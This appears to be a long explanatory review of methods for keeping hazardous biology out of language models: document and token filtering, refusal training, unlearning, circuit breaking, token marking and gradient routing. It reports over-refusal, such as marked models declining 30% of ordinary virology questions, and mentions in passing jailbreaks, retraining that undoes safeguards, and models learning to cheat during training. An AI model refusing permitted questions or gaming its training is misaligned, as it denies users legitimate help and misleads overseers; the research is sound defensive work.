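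The 98% therefore measures how well the list finds research papers and text based on them. Recall could be much lower on forum posts or lecture notes that explain the same point in plain words. A filter's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because a filter that misses one document without technical terms will tend to miss others like it. If the filter found only half of the 40 documents, 20 would remain, and a large model might learn from those.

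The number of copies is also an imperfect guide to what a model learns, because a fairly small increase can greatly change how much it recalls. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text in different proportions. When biographies made up 30% of the text, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts in them. Each biography would have appeared roughly 75 times in that run. At 40%, or roughly 100 appearances, the model recalled about 80% of the facts.

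Longer training did little to help below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times, because the biographies made up only 20% of its text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so a small model does best by using its capacity for patterns that come up constantly, such as grammar. Storing a birthplace is worthwhile only when the fact comes up often enough or the model has spare capacity. The threshold falls as models grow, and the team found the same relationship for real facts from Wikipedia.

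Common facts about disease should still appear often enough to clear such a threshold easily. A fact with 20,000 copies in 500 billion tokens appears about once every 25 million tokens. That is roughly thirteen times as often as the biographies that the 410-million-parameter model learned, which appeared about once every 320 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' models are also about seventeen times as large as that model. The comparison is rough because web pages are less uniform than the biographies, which followed a few sentence patterns.

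A threshold for learning specialised knowledge would make filtering more effective in small models. Even if some sensitive documents remain, they may make up too little of the text for the model to retain much of their content. But a larger model could cross the threshold with the same remaining documents, and the change could be sudden. Gu, Lyu and colleagues warn that results from small models may be almost useless for predicting how well larger ones learn from a small body of text. The warning applies to O'Brien and colleagues' models, which are small by current standards.

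Some evidence points the other way. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering out medicine had a greater effect on larger models, though the largest they tested had only 1.8 billion parameters.

### French from English pages

A filter that judges whole documents can also miss short passages on the subject it is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI trained on English documents, some of which happened to contain a few words of French. In one, the writer says that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is not an imbecile. GPT-2 learned enough from such fragments that its developers could get some basic French out of it with suitable prompts.

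Nobody sorting those documents by language would have called them French. Removing them all would have thrown away a lot of English to get rid of a few foreign words in each. Rathi and Radford also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how strongly individual tokens in the training text influence what a model later writes. That influence varied widely within a single document, so one sentence can matter much more than the page around it.

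A filter that removes only whole documents can miss facts about deadly diseases in documents on other subjects. A news story about travel restrictions, for example, may mention that a virus kills half the people it infects. The story will pass the filter, and the model will learn from that sentence as it would from a medical article. This is another reason to think that knowledge of deadly diseases would survive filtering.

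The GPT-2 case gives sceptics less support on expert detail. A language repeats itself much more than a body of facts does. Nearly every French sentence uses the same small set of words, so fragments about cooking and politics both teach a model how French forms a negative. But a passing remark about one virus does not teach a model an unrelated experimental result about another. GPT-2 also learned only basic French. The equivalent in biology would be the general vocabulary and most common ideas of virology, which a filtered model may well pick up from fragments.

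### Working out a fact that no document states

The inference argument is harder to test because it concerns facts that are missing from the training text. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) begins with the case of a developer who removes every statement of a dangerous biological fact from that text. Hints may remain in other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory methods. The researchers asked whether a model could combine many such hints during training and later use the conclusion, without seeing the hints again or writing out any reasoning. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning.

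In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance or direction from a known city to an unknown place, which had a label such as "City 50337". The unknown places were really Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. To prevent easy guesses, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

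After about 5,000 examples per place, the models could often answer questions about where the place was and what people ate there. They did consistently better than a baseline for how often they would give the right answer by habit. For the distant cities, their distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average. No single training example said that City 50337 was Paris, so the models must have combined information from many of them.

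The team found similar results in four other tasks. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could state whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write down the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them. But the ability was unreliable: GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and smaller models did poorly on complicated patterns. Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to demonstrate the ability, and they say it remains unclear how far it extends to more complex facts or how much it matters in practice.

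The results establish that models can learn something nobody wrote down, but recovering expert biology would be much harder. GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris, including its location and its food, and only had to connect a new label to it, whereas a filter tries to remove the underlying knowledge as well. The model also had thousands of examples that all pointed to the same answer, and a few accurate distances are enough to fix a point on a map. Hints about a particular experimental result are likely to be fewer and to fit many possible results. In pretraining, they would also be scattered among hundreds of billions of unrelated tokens.

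Later research has found other forms of this ability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models could describe behaviour they had learned from training examples that never described it. In other experiments, models absorbed more from sources that later training examples showed to be reliable. These experiments make the city result harder to dismiss as a curiosity, but the models were again detecting strong patterns in their training examples.

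Combining separate facts seems to be harder for a model than remembering them. Chang and colleagues tested this with their invented passages. Some test sentences repeated a sentence from the passage, some paraphrased one, and some could be completed only by combining information from several sentences. Reading the passage raised the model's probability of completing the sentence correctly least for the last kind, although those gains also faded more slowly. In this experiment, the model read all the necessary information in one passage, but to reconstruct a filtered fact, a model might have to combine sentences from documents it read months apart in training, with no sign that they belong together.

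Gu, Jedidi and Lin roughly measured how often small models correctly answer questions whose answers are not in their training text. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters got 0.8% of such questions right in one set and 1.5% in another. When the answer was in the training text, it got 19.6% and 11.4% right. The search for answers covered only the 100 most promising pages for each question, so it may have missed a few that were in the text. If it did, the true rate of inference would be even lower.

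However, many of these questions would be impossible to answer by inference, such as one that asks who plays a character in a television series. Scientific facts are more closely connected, and someone who understands a family of viruses can often make a good guess about a member they have never studied. But expert biology also contains many equally arbitrary facts, such as which strain a laboratory used or which of several plausible outcomes an experiment had. Scientists learn these by doing the experiment or reading about it.

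O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are a more relevant test, although the team did not design them to measure inference. The models were trained on a large amount of general biology, and the answers to some WMDP-Bio questions presumably follow from it. The models still scored close to chance in the cloze format, so there is little sign that models of this size can infer the filtered information from what remains.

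Some sceptics argue that much more capable models will be able to work out whatever a filter removes, because people first discovered that knowledge without being able to read it anywhere. This is hard to dispute in principle. But those people did experiments, often over many years and with many failures. A model without a laboratory has to reason from published results, and where those results leave several possibilities open, even a more intelligent model will not always be able to tell which is true.

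GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to answer Treutlein and colleagues' questions directly, but many newer models write out long chains of reasoning first. They can recall one fact, write it down, recall another and then consider what follows from both. This should make it easier to combine facts from distant parts of the training text. It probably helps most with conclusions that follow from textbook biology and least with arbitrary experimental details, but experiments on models that answer immediately cannot show how much it helps.

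### From famous diseases to rare details

The sceptics are almost certainly right about common knowledge. So many documents mention that smallpox, plague and Ebola kill people, and the filter removes so few of them, that only a very small model would fail to learn it. A model would not need inference for this, though inference would help. Even if a filter removed every direct statement that rabies is fatal, the model could still infer it from stories about people who caught rabies and died.

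Whether a model keeps ordinary medical knowledge depends more on the subject. Thousands of documents explain how vaccines work, and most of them will pass the filter. A treatment for an uncommon infection may appear mainly in research papers and specialist reviews, which O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed most often. A model could lose that harmless and useful knowledge because, like the knowledge the filter targets, it is seldom repeated outside specialist literature.

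*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* concludes that what a model knows depends on how many training documents state the specific fact and connect it to the right name. A paper's citation count is only a partial guide to this. Tutorials, course materials, blog posts and news coverage matter more because they repeat the finding outside the original literature. A filtered model may therefore know little about a virology paper with hundreds of citations if only other virologists discuss its contents. If the research caused a public controversy, the model will probably know that the work was done and roughly what it showed, since newspapers repeat those points but seldom the methods.

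Researchers could test common knowledge directly with O'Brien and colleagues' public models by comparing the probability that the filtered and unfiltered models assign to "fatal" after "Without treatment, rabies is almost always". Repeating this for diseases that range from famous to obscure would show where the filter begins to matter. If the research on repetition is right, the two models should assign similar probabilities for rabies and smallpox, and the difference should grow as the test moves toward diseases that only specialists write about.

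## The case for keeping the knowledge and controlling its use

Even a filter that worked as intended would deny specialised biological knowledge to everyone who uses the model, including people who develop vaccines or treat rare infections. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broad suppression of such knowledge could hold back medicine, public health and defensive research. It recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions, and opposes indiscriminate limits on whole fields of science.

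Filtering is also hard to reverse. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) points out that a developer who changes the definition of hazardous text has to train the model again. The developer also can't count on teaching a filtered model the missing virology afterwards, because models may learn a subject less well from later training than from pretraining, according to evidence cited in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

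Some researchers also argue, on safety grounds, that a model has to recognise dangerous material to refuse it. They would rather let the model learn the material and control what it says or who can ask about it.

### Changing a finished model

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes a model on harmful questions paired with refusals and ordinary questions paired with answers. This method is weak against jailbreaks, and it can also teach a model to refuse harmless questions. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, to refuse questions about hazardous biology. Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Its average on MMLU questions in biology, virology and subjects outside science also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%. Results varied widely between training runs, so a more careful developer could probably do better.

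Unlearning changes a model's internal processing. As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into lists of numbers called activations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which the WMDP-Bio team developed, trains the model to keep its usual activations on ordinary text and to push its activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. Later layers then receive something close to noise. RMU reduced one model's introductory virology score to chance.

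Circuit breaking scrambles activations in a more specific way, by training the model to make its activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the ones it originally produced. Two lists of numbers a and b are perpendicular when a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = 0, so neither has any component in the direction of the other. Any information that later layers took from the original direction should therefore be gone. O'Brien and colleagues did this with small sets of extra parameters at six layers. They also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model to resist it.

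On closed-book tests, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores on WMDP-Bio slightly more, and filtering lowered cloze scores slightly more. Both had little effect on general abilities. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt contained sixteen solved questions, while filtering did better on average against strings of characters chosen to draw out correct answers. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them resist the prompts with solved questions too.

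Based on closed-book results alone, a company that keeps its model on its own servers has little reason to prefer filtering to circuit breaking. Filtering matters much more for open-weight models, because retraining undoes circuit breaking far sooner than it undoes filtering.

Unlearning and circuit breaking don't help the vaccine researcher on their own, since they make the knowledge unusable for everyone. But circuit breaking leaves the model's original parameters unchanged, so a developer could in principle give trusted users access to the knowledge by leaving out the parameters it adds.

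### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee and colleagues at the research lab of NAVER, a South Korean internet company, propose a method called Token Inoculation. It keeps the knowledge but ties it to a special token that the company running the model controls. The method resembles the conditional training that Chen and colleagues considered and set aside.

The team started with finished models and 5,000 documents from the WMDP makers' collection of sensitive biology. They picked out sentences with terms for laboratory manipulation and sentences with clinical or public-health terms, converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged each group. They then scored every sentence in the documents by how far it leaned towards the laboratory group. They put the mark in front of the roughly 40% of sentences that scored above a threshold and continued pretraining the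 models on the marked documents.

They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 questions about the same material, with the mark directly before each hazardous answer. For most of the models, the training data also repeated 500 of these questions without the mark, each followed by a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary questions and conversations helped preserve other abilities. The public version runs without the mark, so the model should refuse hazardous questions and answer the rest.

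| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU average before | MMLU average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 79.2% | 17.9% | 79.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.8% | 26.4% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 17.4% | 63.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.8% | 30.2% | 71.9% | 56.2% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 75.8% | 22.1% | 73.2% | 74.1% |

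With this method, the largest Qwen model scored near 18% on WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous knowledge, and kept 93% of its MMLU average. The other models scored between 17% and 30% on WMDP-Bio and kept between 78% and 101% of their MMLU average. The paper's abstract presents the largest Qwen model's figures as if they applied to all these models.

To compare methods, the team combined safety and usefulness in one number. Safety (S) is the share of the original WMDP-Bio score that has gone, and usefulness (U) is the share of the original MMLU virology score that remains. In the largest Qwen model, the virology score fell from 53.6% to 48.2%:

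- S = 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.77
- U = 48.2/53.6 = 0.90
- Combined score = 2SU/(S + U) = 0.83

RMU reached 0.69 on the same model and refusal training 0.42.

The methods differ more when the model has to write out an answer. On WMDP-Bio questions without answer options, the marked model refused 87.9% of the time. The RMU model almost never refused and got 91.2% of the questions wrong. A wrong answer can still contain usable details, and at least one of three language-model judges found such details in 13.8% of the RMU model's responses, compared with 6.9% for the marked model and 3.5% for the model with refusal training. Refusal training was therefore still the safest method on this measure.

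Marking also caused many unnecessary refusals. The marked model refused 30.1% of the virology exam questions in this format, compared with 48.2% after refusal training and none before either. Its share of correct answers fell only from 34.3% to 29.5%, so it would probably have got most of the refused questions wrong anyway. But keeping the knowledge in the model doesn't help a student if the model refuses to answer their ordinary question about viruses.

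The way the team chose sentences may partly explain this. In a document on the Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, one of the marked sentences is ordinary immunology, listing the immune cells that keep the infection under control. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on how closely a sentence's wording resembles the two groups of terms.

With the mark inserted at the start of its reply, the largest Qwen model scored 80.4% on WMDP-Bio and 53.6% on virology, about the same as before training. A company could therefore use the same model to give vetted scientists full knowledge and refuse the public. Typing the mark into a question did not unlock the knowledge and slightly increased refusals. But Lee and colleagues limit their claim to models that a company runs on its own servers, because anyone who downloaded the model would also control the mark.

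### Whether a model must know what it refuses

Lee and colleagues also argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it has to withhold. They tested this by varying the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. For each model, they calculated selectivity, which is 1 minus the ratio of its refusal rate on virology exam questions to its refusal rate on WMDP-Bio. Selectivity is 0 if the model refuses both sets of questions equally often and 1 if it refuses only the hazardous WMDP-Bio questions.

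Across 24 training runs, models that got more hazardous questions right with the mark present also tended to be more selective, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54. However, all the models started from the same model, which already knew a great deal of hazardous biology. Teaching such a model wrong answers is different from training one without the hazardous material, so the result is weak evidence about filtered models.

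The broader claim that ignorance harms refusal comes largely from research on toxic language. Models that read less abusive text in training were worse at recognising abuse, and developers found it harder to train them to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford tested whether the same is true of a field of knowledge. They compared four models with 1.8 billion parameters:

- a model trained on unfiltered text
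- a model trained without the documents that a classifier had labelled medical
- a model trained on text in which a placeholder replaced every medical token
- a model that could read the medical tokens but received no training in predicting them

Researchers fine-tuned each model to refuse common health questions and follow ordinary instructions, then tested it on new examples of both. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model that could read the medical tokens refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

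Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy for a filtered model because it only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxic language is harder to separate, since an insult may consist of words that often appear in harmless training text. Their explanation fits the model trained with placeholders, but it doesn't clearly explain why removing whole documents worked so poorly. Perhaps the remaining documents contained enough medical words to keep medical text partly familiar to the model.

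This matters for bioweapons filters because O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both removed whole documents. The O'Brien team did not train its filtered models to refuse, so we can't tell from its results whether the same problem would arise. Medicine also makes up much more of ordinary text than the material a bioweapons filter targets, and a model that has lost less may be easier to train.

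A model's familiarity with a topic is also a crude guide to what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on their models' activations and found that filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. If a bioweapons filter has the same effect, the model may recognise that a question is about the part of virology missing from its training data, but not whether it concerns a vaccine or a weapon. It would then have to refuse both kinds of question or answer both, probably badly.

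A model needs much less knowledge to refuse someone who openly states a harmful aim than to recognize a technical question whose danger only an expert would notice. If it knows that pathogens kill people, it can learn to refuse to help spread one, even if it has no idea how anyone would do it. Ignorance is more likely to cause trouble with the technical questions, but a model that doesn't know the answers to them also has less to reveal.

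### Steering a subject into removable parameters

Gradient routing lets a model learn a sensitive subject but is meant to confine that knowledge to parameters the developer can later remove. Each training step calculates gradients, which determine how much to change each parameter and in which direction. A developer can set some gradients to zero to control which parameters learn from which text. Cloud and colleagues proposed the method in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking.

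The developer first reserves a small part of every layer for the forget domain, the subject the public version should not know. In the larger model tested, the reserved part of each layer was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token afterwards. The other parameters are for general use. The developer then sorts the training text into three groups, each with its own rule.

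| Training text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as other subjects | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

For text in the forget domain, the program calculates all the gradients and then sets those of the general parameters to zero, so only the reserved parameters learn from the text. For text labelled as other subjects, the program switches off the reserved parameters, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero to remove what they have learned.

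Selective Gradient Masking was designed for classifiers that make mistakes. Suppose a classifier misses a page of virology. With an ordinary filter, the model would learn from that page as from any other. Under Selective Gradient Masking, the page falls into the uncertain group, where it can change any parameter. But the reserved parameters have already specialised in virology, so they store most of what the model learns from the page, and removing them later removes most of that knowledge too. Shilov and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring the gradients, which showed that unlabelled text from the forget domain mainly changed the reserved parameters.

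They tested the effect of such mistakes on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

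965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%

Leakage stayed at or below about 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, whereas a filter's leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although all of these models are tiny.

The method made the model somewhat worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model's final English loss was about equal to a filtered model's 80% of the way through training. Spanish is also easier to isolate than hazardous virology, which shares most of its vocabulary with medicine.

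In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels to identify biology articles. At any level of general performance, this model knew less biology than models trained with either a narrow or a wide filter. The method reduced general performance by the equivalent of about 5% of the computation spent on general knowledge. The team measured only loss because they judged their models too small for a meaningful score on WMDP-Bio.

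### Several versions from one training run

A developer who uses gradient routing can give vetted users the full model and everyone else a version without the reserved parameters. But the full model is useful to a medical researcher only if it has learned biology well. Under the strictest training rule, the full Wikipedia model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% as much computation. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text change some of the general parameters too, the full model learned much more biology, and the reduced version still lost most of it.

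Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added small modules to every layer of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Training on a subject's text always updated that subject's module, but updated the shared parameters only half the time. When training on general text, they sometimes switched on a random module so that the shared parameters would work with or without it.

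A developer can switch each of four modules on or off independently, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate run for each version. Roland and colleagues compared the five versions with one module or none switched on to five filtered models, which together took five times as much computation to train. The modular versions performed about as well as the filtered models on the subjects they kept and about as badly on those they lacked. This was broadly true in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

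The team then left half of the training text unlabelled. They measured how much a model knew about the subjects it was meant to lack by finding how far through training an ordinary model had reached the same loss on them. The filtered models matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, so the filter had achieved little. The modular model matched one 60% of the way through. A small model's loss on a virology paper falls largely because the model learns general English, so this figure does not mean that the modular model had kept 60% of the virology.

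Roland and colleagues warn that a dangerous subject may be impossible to separate cleanly from a useful one if the two overlap heavily. For example, they trained their virology module on papers from Europe PMC, an archive of biomedical research that covers treatment and prevention as well as sensitive work, so switching the module off also removes ordinary specialist virology. They also don't know whether later fine-tuning, which every commercial chatbot goes through, would weaken the separation. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have used the approach in that later stage, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, but to remove cheating that models had learned during training rather than dangerous knowledge.

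For the public, a model with its virology module switched off would be much like one trained on filtered data. It should still know that smallpox and Ebola kill, but it would have the same gaps in specialist medicine. Gradient routing also lets the developer offer a second version, without those gaps, to people it trusts.

### Deciding who gets the full version

All of these arrangements depend on the developer being able to tell who should have access. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse, also proposes several levels of access. Developers would remove one category of content from pretraining, and models would refuse requests for it from everyone except researchers who check the filter. Verified scientists under institutional oversight could use a second category, with tighter limits for the most dangerous pathogens, and harmless biology would be open to all.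 A developer can therefore combine filtering with controlled access.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest another combination for models that stay on a company's servers. The company could train the model on filtered data and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. The database would be easier to correct than the model, and the company could change the access rules without retraining the model.

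Controlled access has partial precedents in other fields. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends secure computing environments in which approved researchers work with hazardous pathogen data under a signed agreement and continuous monitoring. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) similarly argues for giving authorised defenders access to stronger cybersecurity tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google DeepMind already limits its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers, but only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards.

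For language models, most of this is still only planned. *BioTIER* notes that systems for verifying users through their institutions exist in related fields, but nobody has systematically introduced them for AI and biosecurity. Such checks could exclude a doctor at a small clinic or a scientist without a well-known employer, and a confirmed affiliation does not prove good intentions.

Controlled access also requires a company to stay in charge of the model. For open-weight models, Roland and colleagues propose that the developer delete the sensitive modules before release. Vetted scientists would then have to get the full version from the developer's servers.

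## How much text would have to go: experiments that removed all of medicine or biology

A bioweapon filter leaves most text about deadly disease in place, so a developer who wanted a model that had never learned that diseases kill would have to remove all of medicine, and perhaps more. Two teams have removed subjects of that size, though neither was trying to make a model that didn't know about deadly diseases. Their models were too small to show any knowledge of biological weapons, so they used broader subjects that a small model can learn. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to keep biology. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from Wikipedia, and then neighbouring sciences too, to compare filtering with their own method, which confines knowledge to parameters that can be removed.

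### Whole documents or single words

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because, in early experiments, even the largest models trained on ordinary web text did so poorly on medical questions that a filter's effect would have been hard to see.

Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, human physiology, immunology, virology and disease in general, but not public health, epidemiology, psychiatry or pregnancy. Under this definition, part of an article on an epidemic's death toll was text to keep, though the classifier would probably still have flagged the disease's name and symptoms.

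They used the three filters from their refusal tests. One removed whole documents, one replaced medical tokens (words or parts of words) with a placeholder, and one left those tokens readable but did not train the model to predict them.

A word filter needs a classifier trained on labelled words, and such labels are hard to get. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. They labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to adjacent words that activated at least one, so that it would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

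This was too slow to run on the full collection, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads each passage in both directions because the words on either side of "virus" show whether the passage is about disease or computer security. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web documents.

Deleting every document in which the classifier found a medical word would remove about 77% of the collection. In 37% of the documents, more than a tenth of the words were medical. The true figures may be somewhat lower because the classifier makes mistakes, and the collection consists of educational pages, which probably contain more medicine than the web as a whole.

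The document filter removed 18 of every 100 documents. Only about half the words in those 18 were medical, so the filter removed a lot of harmless text. It also left a lot of medical text in place, since at least 59 of the 82 documents it kept still had some medical words.

To compare word filters and document filters fairly, Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of the text. When the two filters raised the loss on medical papers by the same amount, the word filter worsened the model's predictions of biology papers less.

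### Medical exams and questions about botulism

The team gave its largest models extra training on multiple-choice questions, then tested them on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on a set based on the US medical licensing exam. All the filtered models scored close to chance on both. The cloze format gave similar results.

They also trained the models to hold conversations and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. The paper gives two sets of figures for the word filters. In the main text, the answers are four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's and ten times less correct. In a figure caption, the drop is three times for relevance and coherence and "up to" twenty times for correctness.

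The figures for correctness are compatible if a tenfold drop is typical of the two word filters and the larger drop is twentyfold. The figures for relevance and coherence differ slightly, perhaps because of rounding. The answers seem to have been three to four times less relevant and coherent, and at least ten times less correct. The document filter had a smaller effect. None of the filters made the models' answers to ordinary, non-medical requests much worse.

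The paper prints answers to five randomly chosen questions. Two are about infectious or food-borne disease, and this table summarises the answers.

| Model | How adults get botulism | How a cold differs from Covid |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | From contaminated food; the illness can be life-threatening | Describes a cold's symptoms and how long they last |
| Medical documents removed | From food poisoning, but with the wrong bacteria and toxins | Gives temperatures as if for weather, then real symptoms such as coughing |
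| Medical words readable but not predicted | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | Gives freezing temperatures, but calls Covid a virus |
| Medical words replaced | From cell division | Describes both as a lack of heat |

Of all the published experiments' results, these answers come closest to showing a model that lacks common knowledge of disease. The model trained with placeholders apparently hadn't learned that botulism is connected to food. It seems to have learned "cold" only as a word for low temperature, presumably because the filter had hidden the word wherever it meant an illness.

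The document-filtered model kept more medical knowledge. It still connected botulism with bad food and Covid with coughing, even though the filter had removed nearly a fifth of all documents in an attempt to remove all medical text. A bioweapon filter removes much less text on a much narrower subject, so it should leave far more of this knowledge intact.

Single answers from small models are weak evidence, and a second attempt might have produced different mistakes. Rathi and Radford also did not test whether their models knew that particular diseases kill. The model that said bullying causes botulism might still have given "died" a high probability after "He caught the plague and".

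### What a slowdown of 7,000 times means

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times for the version with placeholders, compared with about 30 times for the document filter. Both figures are for models with 1.8 billion parameters. To calculate them, the team first measured a filtered model's loss on medical papers. They then used the results of the unfiltered models to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

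compute slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

These figures can be converted into model sizes because the team increased training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with the square of a model's size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, and 1.8 billion divided by 84 is about 22 million. The model trained with placeholders therefore predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. By the same calculation, the document-filtered model matched an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

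The larger figure, a slowdown of 7,000 times, is less certain than it looks, because the team appears to have extended the curve beyond the models it trained. In the main experiments, training the largest model took only about 890 times as much computation as training the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. The figure of 30 lies well within that range.

Large slowdowns can also come from fairly modest differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation and the exponent is invented for illustration. A model trained with 30 times less computation would then have a loss 19% higher, and one trained with 7,000 times less would have a loss 56% higher. The second model would be clearly worse, but it would not have 7,000 times less knowledge.

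Part of the loss may not reflect missing knowledge. A model that was not trained to produce medical words will give them very low probabilities, even where it has partly learned what should come next. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss unfairly favours the version that leaves the words readable, which is partly why they ran the exams and health questions. Shilov and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding one adjustable number for each token in the vocabulary. After training, they tuned these numbers to correct probabilities that were consistently too low, before measuring the loss. Rathi and Radford do not describe such a correction, and their slowdown might have been much smaller with one.

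The slowdown is a comparison between two models trained from scratch on general text. Someone who wanted to restore the medical knowledge could train the filtered model on medical papers alone, so the slowdown also doesn't measure how much training that would take.

### Biology lost along with medicine

The word filters slightly lowered the models' exam scores in biology but not in other sciences or in subjects outside science. Rathi and Radford consider biology the hardest subject to protect because it is the closest to medicine.

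Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a larger downside to filtering when they trained their own filtered models on the same collection of web pages. These models served as a comparison for their main method, which goes beyond filtering by training a model to predict medical text badly. Their document filter removed 20% of the text, and their word filter removed 15% for the three smaller models and 20% for the largest. The table shows how much each filter raised the models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filter.

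| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, word filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 |

The word filter removed about twice as much medicine as the document filter, but it also raised loss on biology about twice as much. With either filter, loss on biology rose between 24% and 35% as much as loss on medicine. Loss on other subjects hardly changed.

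This does not contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared filters that had the same effect on medicine. A document filter strict enough to match the word filter there might have damaged biology even more. But the word filter was not noticeably more selective at these settings. A developer who removes enough medicine to make a model ignorant of botulism should expect to lose a good deal of biology as well. The subjects also overlap, since an exam question about how the kidneys work could count as either.

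### Recognising medicine without understanding it

Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical text but were worse at telling infectious disease from neurology. The small gap in recognising medical words shrank as the models grew.

The models trained with word filters had the most trouble separating the two fields. The document-filtered model did better, probably because the documents it read still mentioned many diseases by name. The team ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters, so it's unclear whether larger models would have the same difficulty.

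This is a practical drawback for developers who remove a whole subject, because a model that confuses an infection with a stroke cannot warn a user that the infection is contagious.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models mentioned earlier, Shilov and colleagues labeled each article with only its most likely topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. A narrow filter removed only these, while a wide filter also removed the articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained more on the remaining articles.

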